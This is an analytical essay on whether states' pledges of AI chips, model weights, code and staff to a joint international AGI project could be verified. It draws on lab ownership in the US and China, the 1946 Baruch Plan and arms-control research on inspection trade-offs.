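# Verifying state pledges of AI labs to a joint international project

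## What a state would be pledging, and who owns it

A joint project is an AI development project that two or more states fund, staff and oversee. Under several proposals, the United States, China and European states would set one up by pooling their leading AI labs on equal terms. A single project is attractive because it could slow down when a system looks dangerous without falling behind a rival. Each state would pledge to contribute chips, models, know-how or staff, and its partners would want to know whether it had kept that pledge.

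The labs differ widely in who owns them and in how much outsiders can see. China is a party-state, where one ruling party directs the government and can direct companies. It may be able to pledge its labs' participation and order them to comply, but foreigners would struggle to inspect them. Many people expect private labs in a democracy to be easier to inspect but harder for the government to compel to take part.

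No state has signed a deal pledging its AI labs to a joint international project. One of the more concrete designs is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The design is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. China would not be a founder, since the United States would presumably refuse, but the founders would encourage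 it to join. The design is still useful here because any such project has to settle what its members contribute.

### The parts of a lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models. It holds its parts in different ways, and a government that pledges "its labs" could mean all of those parts or only some.

The bulkiest part is compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A partner can count chips on arrival, and the state that handed them over no longer has them. But chips vary greatly in quality, so a pledged number means little until the contract names the type of chip. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent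 says* (2026). Labs also rent much of their compute, sometimes abroad. In the same week as Bessent's remarks, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If a Chinese lab trains its best model on rented machines in a third country, Beijing cannot hand those machines over. It could pledge the lease at most, and the landlord or the landlord's government might object.

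Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and copy it. They are a file, so the giver loses nothing by sharing them unless it also deletes its own copy. A partner can quickly confirm that the file works by running it. It is much harder to confirm that it is the lab's best model, and the public record is a poor guide. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, describes how Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, and how Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also mentions employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who are reportedly worried that unreleased internal models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. So labs in both countries already have unreleased models that are better than the ones they publish, or at least different.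 Pledging weights that anyone can download would add nothing to a joint project, so a valuable pledge would have to include unreleased models.

A lab uses training code and data to make its next model. These are files, like weights, but a partner would find them harder to judge. It can run a finished model in minutes, but to find out whether a training recipe is complete, it has to follow the recipe, at least on a small scale, and check the result. The lab may not have the right to share some of the data, because it licensed the material from publishers or collected it from customers under privacy law.

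A state would also be pledging know-how, such as which experiments failed, which shortcuts work, and how to keep a training run going when some of its many thousands of chips break down. Much of this is in people's heads, so a state can contribute it only by contributing the people. Unlike everything else on the list, staff can refuse, resign, or turn up and say little. A government can count the engineers it sends, but that count is almost no evidence of what they are willing to share.

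The last items are the contracts a lab operates under, such as those covering cloud leases, power supply, chip orders, investors' rights and obligations to customers. A partner can check these contracts by reading them, but transferring them is harder because the other party to each one may have to consent.

Forethought's design avoids much of this by not transferring labs. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would have its own data centres, half of them in the United States and the rest spread over the other founding members, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. If the technique proves feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that no state could use them without the agreement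 of two-thirds of the founders. Members would mostly contribute money, sites and a promise about their own conduct. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are on the list of founders because the world's chip production depends on their companies, and their commitments to supply the project could matter more than any lab they have.

### Who owns the labs

Shareholders own the American frontier labs. Alphabet, a listed company, owns Google DeepMind, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised their capital from investors, including large technology companies. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), by an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a small group of very large companies that receives most of the money invested. This concentration helps a government that wants to pledge labs, because it has few owners to bargain with. The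 government would still have to hire, buy or compel the labs, and the extent of its legal powers to do so is disputed.

Most Chinese AI developers are companies, though people often picture them as state labs. All five that Thorbecke discusses (Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba) are companies. Kulacki, drawing on a Chinese academic who spoke at a meeting in Tokyo, describes hundreds of small and medium-sized firms competing with one another, with private entrepreneurs and local and regional governments making investment decisions from the bottom up. There are exceptions, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, but the best-known Chinese models mostly come from elsewhere.

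DeepSeek is the most instructive case because its funding details are public and have been changing. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, 2026). Its June 2026 funding round was roughly the reverse of a state taking over a lab, because the investors, who put in more than 50 billion yuan, had to do so through a limited partnership that Liang manages (The Business Times, *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure*, 2026).

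The next round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026) summarises a breakdown obtained by The Information. State-owned investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in June. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into each round, which was more or less all of the state money in the first. Over the two rounds together, state investors supplied about 19% and technology companies about 42%, with Tencent alone contributing 20 billion yuan. These are shares of the money raised, not of the company or its votes, and Liang's partnership shows how much funding and control can differ. But a rise from 2% to 27% in four months is large, so it is probably worth checking after the next round whether DeepSeek can still be described as simply private.

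The Chinese state also has influence that does not depend on owning shares. Kulacki also says that the people who ultimately control Chinese AI development are a very small group at the top of the Communist Party, who see the technology as one tool of government among many. This is compatible with the first half of his account, since the party can overrule the founders and local officials who decide what to build. Recent policy has given the founders somewhat more room. In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke point to an April 2025 law that strengthened the protection of private business, and they report no sign of major investment in a Chinese "Manhattan-type" project for AGI. However, their essay predates DeepSeek's two funding rounds, and outside researchers would be likely to miss a secret project.

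Because of this mixed ownership, a Chinese pledge of everything the country's developers have would include the property of hundreds of firms, and some of their founders would have good commercial reasons to keep something back. A company could hide chips from its own government as well as from the US government, so China could break its pledge without its leaders intending to or even knowing.

Europe has few private frontier labs, of which Mistral AI in Paris is the best known. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, so Britain could not pledge it without dealing with Alphabet and probably with the US government. European governments directly control computing centres they paid for, including the supercomputers that the European Union and its member states fund together through EuroHPC. A European pledge would therefore offer much more in compute that governments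 can deliver themselves than in models.

### Fixed-amount pledges and full pledges

States could make two kinds of pledge about any of these parts. In a fixed-amount pledge, a state promises to hand over a stated quantity, whatever else it keeps. In a full pledge, it promises to hand over everything of a given kind, so that no rival effort remains outside the project.

Partners can ask whether what they receive is authentic and complete. It is authentic if it matches its description in the pledge, and complete if it includes everything the pledge covers.

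Suppose a state hands over 100,000 real, working chips and hides 50,000 more. The contribution is authentic, and if the state pledged 100,000 chips, it has kept its pledge and is free to keep the other 50,000. But if it pledged all its chips, it has broken the pledge by keeping back a third of them, even though every chip in the project's data centre passes every test.

Inspectors can check authenticity on the project's own premises, because they need access only to the goods they have received. To check that a full pledge is complete, they have to look for things the state has not shown them, which could be anywhere in the country or rented outside it. For a fixed-amount pledge, they only have to count what arrived. Whether a state is open or closed mostly affects the search for what it has not shown, since a closed state's chips are no harder to test once they are in a partner's building.

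A state that hands over the weights of every model it has, but keeps copies, still has its rival effort. Because weights, code and know-how can all be copied, a full pledge of them has to include a promise to stop using them outside the project. Forethought's design comes close to this by having members ban frontier training runs outside the project. Members could keep their remaining chips for other work, so this is a little less than a full pledge of compute, but an inspector would face much the same problem, because they would also have to search for forbidden training runs.

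The kind of pledge a deal needs depends on its purpose. If the partners want to share costs or do safety research together, fixed amounts are enough, and a partner's hidden reserve is a minor problem at worst. Forethought's note sets a more ambitious goal, at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development, which would allow the project to pause for months at a critical point without anyone overtaking it. Fixed amounts cannot secure that monopoly, because a state could hand over the 100,000 chips it had pledged and use its remaining chips to keep racing toward AGI.

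### Where the diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either kind of pledge. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. During the visit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This agreement is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list of results, which Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

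According to the White House, both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's list uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is hard to see how a joint project with a board and voting shares could stay within that limit.

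Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told reporters that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but, as Thorbecke points out, gave no details. At the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

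The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human control of military decisions. No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and Bessent described its scope in two different ways in the interview that AsiaOne carried. In one sentence he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Elsewhere he spoke only of major operations. Without a text, nobody can say which version China accepted, so nobody could check whether China was keeping to it. Bessent added that American labs needed to maintain their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is close to an argument against pooling.

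Neither the September agreement nor the November talks included a pledge of all or part of any lab, so whether unequal openness would spoil such a pledge is still a debate among analysts. They hold three main views. The first, shared by a proposal for a joint US-China lab, is that partners can check pooled contributions well enough whoever owns the labs. The second is that a closed state could hide so much more than an open one that equal terms are impossible. The third is that the weakness lies with open states, which may be unable to deliver the private labs they have promised.

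## The view that pooled contributions can be checked

People who think that states could verify a joint project, whoever owns the labs, rely mainly on how it differs from much of arms control. A pooling agreement requires a state to hand something over, which its partners can then examine, whereas arms control often requires a state to show that it is not doing something anywhere on its territory.

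The fullest case for this view is *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), by Harack, Trager and a large group of colleagues led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They sorted possible AI agreements into five types and judged whether states could check each one, both with what exists today and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Checkable today? | After five years of effort? |
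|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | Pooling towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding | No | Maybe |
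| Regulate | Rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers carry a condition because a state that sends chips or research abroad can no longer see how they are used. In a pooling agreement, the resources go to a new institution that the members oversee together. States regularly set up such institutions, and Harack and colleagues argue that these normally give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the common resources. A member with its own officials on the board and engineers on site may need little further inspection.

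Regulation is harder to check because an inspector has to find out what somebody else's computers are calculating. If two governments agreed to limit the models they train, each would need evidence about huge numbers of chips it does not control, and that evidence could expose military or commercial secrets that a rival could use. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assumed that developers will be able to split training among many small data centres, so inspectors could not watch only the largest ones. Pooling avoids most of these problems because a partner only has to see inside a shared site.

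Supporters of this view cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a high-stakes precedent. It put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority in the 1950s, which shows that states will sometimes pool industries that matter for war. But all six members were democracies, so it is weak evidence about a project that includes a closed society.

The verdict on pooling is also narrow. Harack and colleagues argue that members can see whether the project misuses what they gave it, which does not help an American official who wonders what China kept at home. The example they rated is pooling towards goals such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, where partners would have little reason to care what anyone held back. They also say that members can provide money, chips, access to data centres and staff in verifiable ways. That supports the claim that partners can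 tell whether a contribution is authentic, but not whether it is complete.

### A lab that has to stay the best

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor in Houston, consider what a state might hold back. They reject AI disarmament because a frontier model, unlike a missile, is also useful for science, medicine and business. But a model costs nothing to copy, so if the leading country gave each new model to the other, the second country would catch up at once and there would be little left to race for. They see credibility as the obstacle, because one country could share an inferior model while it built a better one in secret.

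Goldstein and Salib propose a joint lab that is the best in the world. Each country would have access to whatever the lab makes, so as long as the lab stayed at the frontier, each would know that it was at the frontier too. The lab would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a top American lab and a top Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay, and both governments would channel their AI investment into it, which they think would quickly give it the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, since a good model is not much use to a country that can run only a few copies of it.

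This argument relies more on incentives than on inspection. A state does not have to prove that it has no secret lab if any secret lab would be worse than the one it already shares. OpenSeek would have the best researchers and most of the chips, so cheating would be expensive and would produce a second-rate model. Partners could then tolerate a hidden effort if they knew it was small, which is much easier to establish than that no hidden effort exists.

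A small hidden effort might be enough, because a secret lab's government would already have the joint lab's latest model. If that government holds the weights, it can copy them and train the model further in private, and it would need compute only for the extra training. Each advance at OpenSeek would also help the secret lab. Forethought's proposal to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members might prevent this, but it fits badly with a plan that gives each country its own version to run.

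The merger would also leave out many other labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Moonshot. They would still be competing with OpenSeek in public, so it would have to beat them before anyone worried about hidden rivals. The partners also couldn't split inference compute equally without knowing how much each country has. Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the partners would count it, and a country that hid some of its chips would end up with more than its half.

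### The same idea in 1946

American officials had considered a similar solution for the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control, and the committee appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board set out its plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

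The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would not work. Peaceful and military programmes use much the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of work that was lawful in itself. Inspection would also take many people, and the consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant enriching uranium. Looking for signs of bad faith all day would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were watching. Foreigners questioning workers of every rank would cause friction, and the consultants expected Americans to dislike it as much as anyone.

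They proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material suitable for bombs, and do all the research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research, some of it under licence. An inspector who found a uranium mine in national hands would not have to ask what the uranium was for, because the mine itself would be the violation. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". They argued that it is much easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules.

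The Authority had to be the world's best-informed developer as well as enforce the rules, because inspectors can't look for a factory that works on a principle they don't know about. Its scientists would visit national laboratories as colleagues and notice things that a visiting inspector might miss. In case the scheme failed, the consultants also planned for the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one state seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs.

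All this depended on some favorable facts about atomic energy. Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which had few commercial uses and, as far as anyone knew, occurred in high concentrations only in special geological conditions. The consultants also thought that the effort from mine to bomb was so large, and parts of it so unusual, that a state should be unable to hide it.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its lead in knowledge and the danger signal. He added punishment, which the consultants had deliberately not discussed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The treaty would set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no state could use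 its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs only after the controls were working. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2005) summary of the offer, it would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

Moscow wanted the ban on weapons to come first. Within days Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the US ambassador, reported to Washington. In a February 1947 speech, printed in the *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko said that the American plan would preserve one country's monopoly and put off the ban indefinitely. He also objected to an authority that could own and manage plants. He agreed that violators should be punished, but only by the procedure in the UN Charter, which required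 all five great powers to agree.

The dispute was not really about inspection. Gromyko told a UN committee in July 1946 that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, and the American consultants had said something similar. Perhaps no wording would have satisfied Moscow. The introduction to the Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the UN commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government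 history, and the Soviet Union continued its crash programme to build a bomb.

The episode provides a good argument for verifying by monopoly but no evidence that it works, because the scheme never took effect. It also suggests that a state that is behind may refuse a plan with sound verification if the plan lets the leader keep its advantage until everyone else has opened up to inspection.

### What would count as a red light for AI

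An AI version of the 1946 plan would let only the joint project do frontier training, so any other frontier run would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Under Forethought's proposal, members would accept such a ban. Harack and colleagues describe a variant of pooling in which states pursue "systemically risky" AI only in a single project. They use the term for AI that could significantly affect humanity as a whole.

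A forbidden training run does not stand out the way a uranium mine does. Data centres have many lawful uses, and from the outside, a building full of chips training a banned model can look much like one answering customers' questions. An inspector would have to find out what a lawful facility was doing, which is the task Barnard and colleagues thought hopeless. For a treaty to have a signal as simple as their red light, it would have to give the project every large data centre, including those that run ordinary commercial services. That would demand far more of private companies than a ban on frontier training would.

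Harack and colleagues accept that the single-project variant needs this ban, together with broad regulation of AI development elsewhere. They also say that states cannot verify that type of regulation today. Their conclusion that pooled contributions can be checked therefore does not cover the kind of pooling that would end a race. They are optimistic about the next few years, if governments install verification hardware in data centres and build a neutral data centre that all the partners monitor. But such hardware can only monitor data centres that inspectors know about. For undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues rely on satellite images and intelligence, which make a false declaration riskier but do not rule it out.

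They are even more doubtful that contributions of knowledge can be checked. A partner can often check the research it receives, for example by repeating the work, but they concede that it may be impossible to know whether a state has done other research in secret. One remedy would be to confine all research of a given kind to a few facilities with limited staff and monitor everything they send out. Another would be to compare several independent sources of evidence, since a state would presumably struggle to falsify all of them consistently. Both should make cheating harder, but neither would detect a team working somewhere that nobody had thought to look.

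Pooling leaves fewer resources to search for. Harack and colleagues observe that resources in a common project may be hard for a state to take back, and that claims about its remaining resources become easier to check. Suppose American analysts believe that China has between 900,000 and 1.1 million advanced chips, and China hands over 900,000. The maximum number that could be working for a rival effort falls from 1.1 million to 200,000, which is a real gain in security. But the analysts are just as uncertain as before, since China could have anywhere from zero to 200,000 chips left.

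Whether 200,000 chips would matter depends on how much a secret lab could do with them. If it could only fall further behind, Goldstein and Salib's answer works and the partners can ignore the secret lab. If it could take the joint lab's newest model and improve on it, the joint lab would stop being the best in the world, and its members would not know because they can compare its models only with published ones. So the partners can rely on the joint lab being the best only if they have some other way to rule out a serious hidden rival.

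The optimists have a good case that fixed-amount pledges can be checked, since partners only have to verify what arrives and how the project uses it. They have not yet proven this for full pledges. To do so, they would need to establish the most a state could hide and show that a hidden lab of that size could not get ahead.

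## The view that unequal openness rules out equal terms

A state's partners would have to look far beyond the joint project's buildings to find out how much the state could be hiding. Some analysts think a closed state could not allow this, or would lose much more than an open state by allowing it. They rely mainly on research into arms control, where governments have refused inspections even when they had no banned weapons to hide.

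### Why inspection can make a state less safe

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway, which would save them the great expense of the race. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so something must be stopping it from doing so.

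They model two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in weapons. An investment costs money and succeeds only some of the time. The watching state learns about investments only through a signal, which never gives a false alarm but sometimes misses an investment. It misses fewer if the first state has opened itself to monitoring. Both states know everything else, including how each would do in a war or an arms race.

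Monitoring may also reveal more than whether the state is arming. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may notice how to attack it, or recruit a spy there. Either would give the inspecting state an advantage in a conflict with the inspected one.

A deal works by rewarding restraint and withdrawing the reward from a cheat. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a state that stays closed will keep such a deal when:

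(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret investment succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

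Suppose an attempt to cheat has a 10% chance of success and costs 1, and the deal is worth 10. If successful cheating would bring a gain of 30, the watching state needs only an 11% chance of detecting an attempt. If the gain would be 80, it needs at least a 67% chance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI is a hard case. Anyone who believes the first state to build AGI could dominate the others will think the gain from cheating is very large, and will want very good monitoring.

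If outside intelligence is not good enough, the state has to open up to monitoring. That monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For example, if reassurance requires a 67% chance of detection and anything above 50% leaves the inspected state dangerously exposed, no level of access will work. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman model two states that both arm and monitor each other, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

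In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. So the obstacle is what else inspectors learn, and better inspection methods could reduce that.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq is the clearest example of a state that refused inspection even though it didn't have the weapons its enemies were looking for. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. He lived in palaces large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the office that concealed weapons also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. American officials took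 his refusals as evidence that he had weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years, so the naval treaties did not need inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have needed them, because a factory could switch from civilian to military planes and conscripts could return to civilian life. Britain opposed such inspections because its military stocks were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if France, a fellow democracy, saw these shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

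The Cold War cases show that the trade-off can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, partly because neither wanted the inspections a freeze required. In the 1970s they agreed on similar limits, because satellites could by then count launchers.

Talks on intermediate-range missiles were harder because these missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. In the second round, it proposed intrusive inspections of a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military had been using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

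Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is not rare. It is harder to show that the problem was decisive each time, because a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can always say that inspectors would be spies. The archives help, since British and American officials voiced the same fear in private, but there is much less evidence of what Soviet officials told one another.

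### Technologies that inspectors cannot tell apart

The severity of the trade-off also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, since inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, what inspectors see reveals more about things they are not there to check.

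They examined 24 weapons technologies and split some by period, making 29 cases. Arms control had the worst prospects in what they call the "dead zone", where uses look alike and the technology is widely integrated. Their five examples are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached only one notable agreement on these, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems.

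Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. In the 1960s American officials could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty did not include inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to put the Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans had no good way to prove that it was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed.

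Civilian and military nuclear plants also look alike, but inspectors have been able to work in them. The plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who visits one learns little about anything else. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they saw no wider threat to their security and thought inspections would reassure Moscow.

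Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and efforts to control it to face insurmountable challenges. They make this forecast in their conclusion, and AI was not one of the cases they studied. They also left out components such as microprocessors, which are what a state would pledge to a joint project. They ask whether states can limit military uses while allowing civilian ones. A ban on all frontier training outside the project would not depend on that distinction, but its inspectors would still have to enter buildings that serve banks, ministries and perhaps the army.

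Integration might be a bigger problem in China. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University. Lu writes that the American strategy concentrates resources on ever stronger models and depends on a handful of companies, while the Chinese strategy spreads computing networks and AI applications through industry and government. If Lu is right, a search for all of China's AI chips would take inspectors into more parts of the economy than a similar search in the United States.

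### How doubt leads to more doubt

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that these problems make one another worse. He considers a US-China agreement to declare all training runs above a certain size, and assumes that both countries want it because each would like some warning of what the other is doing.

A government afraid of spying restricts what inspectors can see. The inspectors are then less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

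Better monitoring technology can leave fewer terms that both sides would accept, because AI systems that are good at detecting a forbidden training run are also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking records. Chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing base is, and a series of routine reports might show how often a lab runs experiments. An inspected state also has to consider what future systems could infer from data it hands over today.

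Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not seismologists' figures. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

His main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what information has left the site. The missile sensor of the 1980s did something like this for one factory. Daley admits that nobody has shown it can be done for a large data centre against a hostile intelligence service. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six verification tasks, but these are much narrower than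 verifying a treaty.

This cycle remains a prediction, because there is no AI treaty in which to observe it. Governments can also escape it. In the missile talks, the United States moved from demanding almost unlimited access to proposing something narrower that both sides could accept.

### What this means for pooling

None of these works is about pooled labs, but Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar problem by comparing two imaginary states. In one, the press is free and civilian firms run the sites that inspectors would visit. In the other, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. The same inspections would be riskier for the second state because they could expose the kind of facts that newspapers in the first would already have printed, such as the condition of the economy or disputes within the government. Coe and Vaynman expect open adversaries to make deals more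 easily with each other than with closed ones.

The same reasoning applies to a full pledge of chips. Suppose each state wants an 80% chance of finding any large hidden reserve of the other's. The press, courts and company accounts already provide a 60% chance in the open state, while outside sources provide only 20% in the closed state. Inspectors therefore have to add 20 points in the open state and 60 in the closed one. If both states accept the same light inspections, the closed state gets the assurance it wants and the open state doesn't. If both accept the same heavy inspections, both get enough assurance, but the closed state reveals far more that its partner didn't already know. Equal inspections therefore leave the states unequal in how much they learn and how much secrecy they lose.

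The CIA reached a similar conclusion in 1951. It estimated that mutual inspections would give the United States relatively more incidental information because the Soviet system was so closed, as Coe and Vaynman report in their appendix. For most of the Cold War, the United States asked for more inspection and the Soviet Union refused. But in the same estimate, the CIA found that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, about which it then knew little. An open society can still keep a particular field secret. American labs' training methods may be such a field today. If so, Chinese inspectors would learn more from a visit than one would expect from a general comparison of the two societies.

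The argument is also weaker against some pledges than others. It hardly affects a fixed-amount pledge, since nobody has to search the country that made it. Under a full pledge that included know-how, a lab would be handing its methods to the project anyway, so inspectors could do little damage by seeing them. The remaining secrets would mostly concern other users of the same data centres, especially armed forces and intelligence agencies, and how a country gets its chips.

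An unequal loss of secrecy does not have to prevent a deal either. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs to create enough value to keep both sides in it, but how they divide that value does not affect whether the deal is possible. A closed state could accept heavier inspections in return for more votes or more computing time. The terms would then be unequal, so the sceptics have a stronger case against equal terms than against pooling altogether. Compensation would probably not be enough if a government believed, as Saddam did, that inspectors might help to overthrow it.

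### The Chinese side

Chinese scholars who write about verification do not generally reject it. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, describes distrust on both sides. In Beijing, tests based on American companies' closed models look inseparable from those companies' interests, while a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University, also complains that American safety terms have ended up "giving export controls a respectable name". When the same terms describe a real danger and justify shutting out a competitor, it is hard to tell which purpose they serve.

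Dong nevertheless thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating. The essay recommends tests that third parties can repeat, records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. These would help a partner check how a model behaves, but would not show whether a state had other models or chips.

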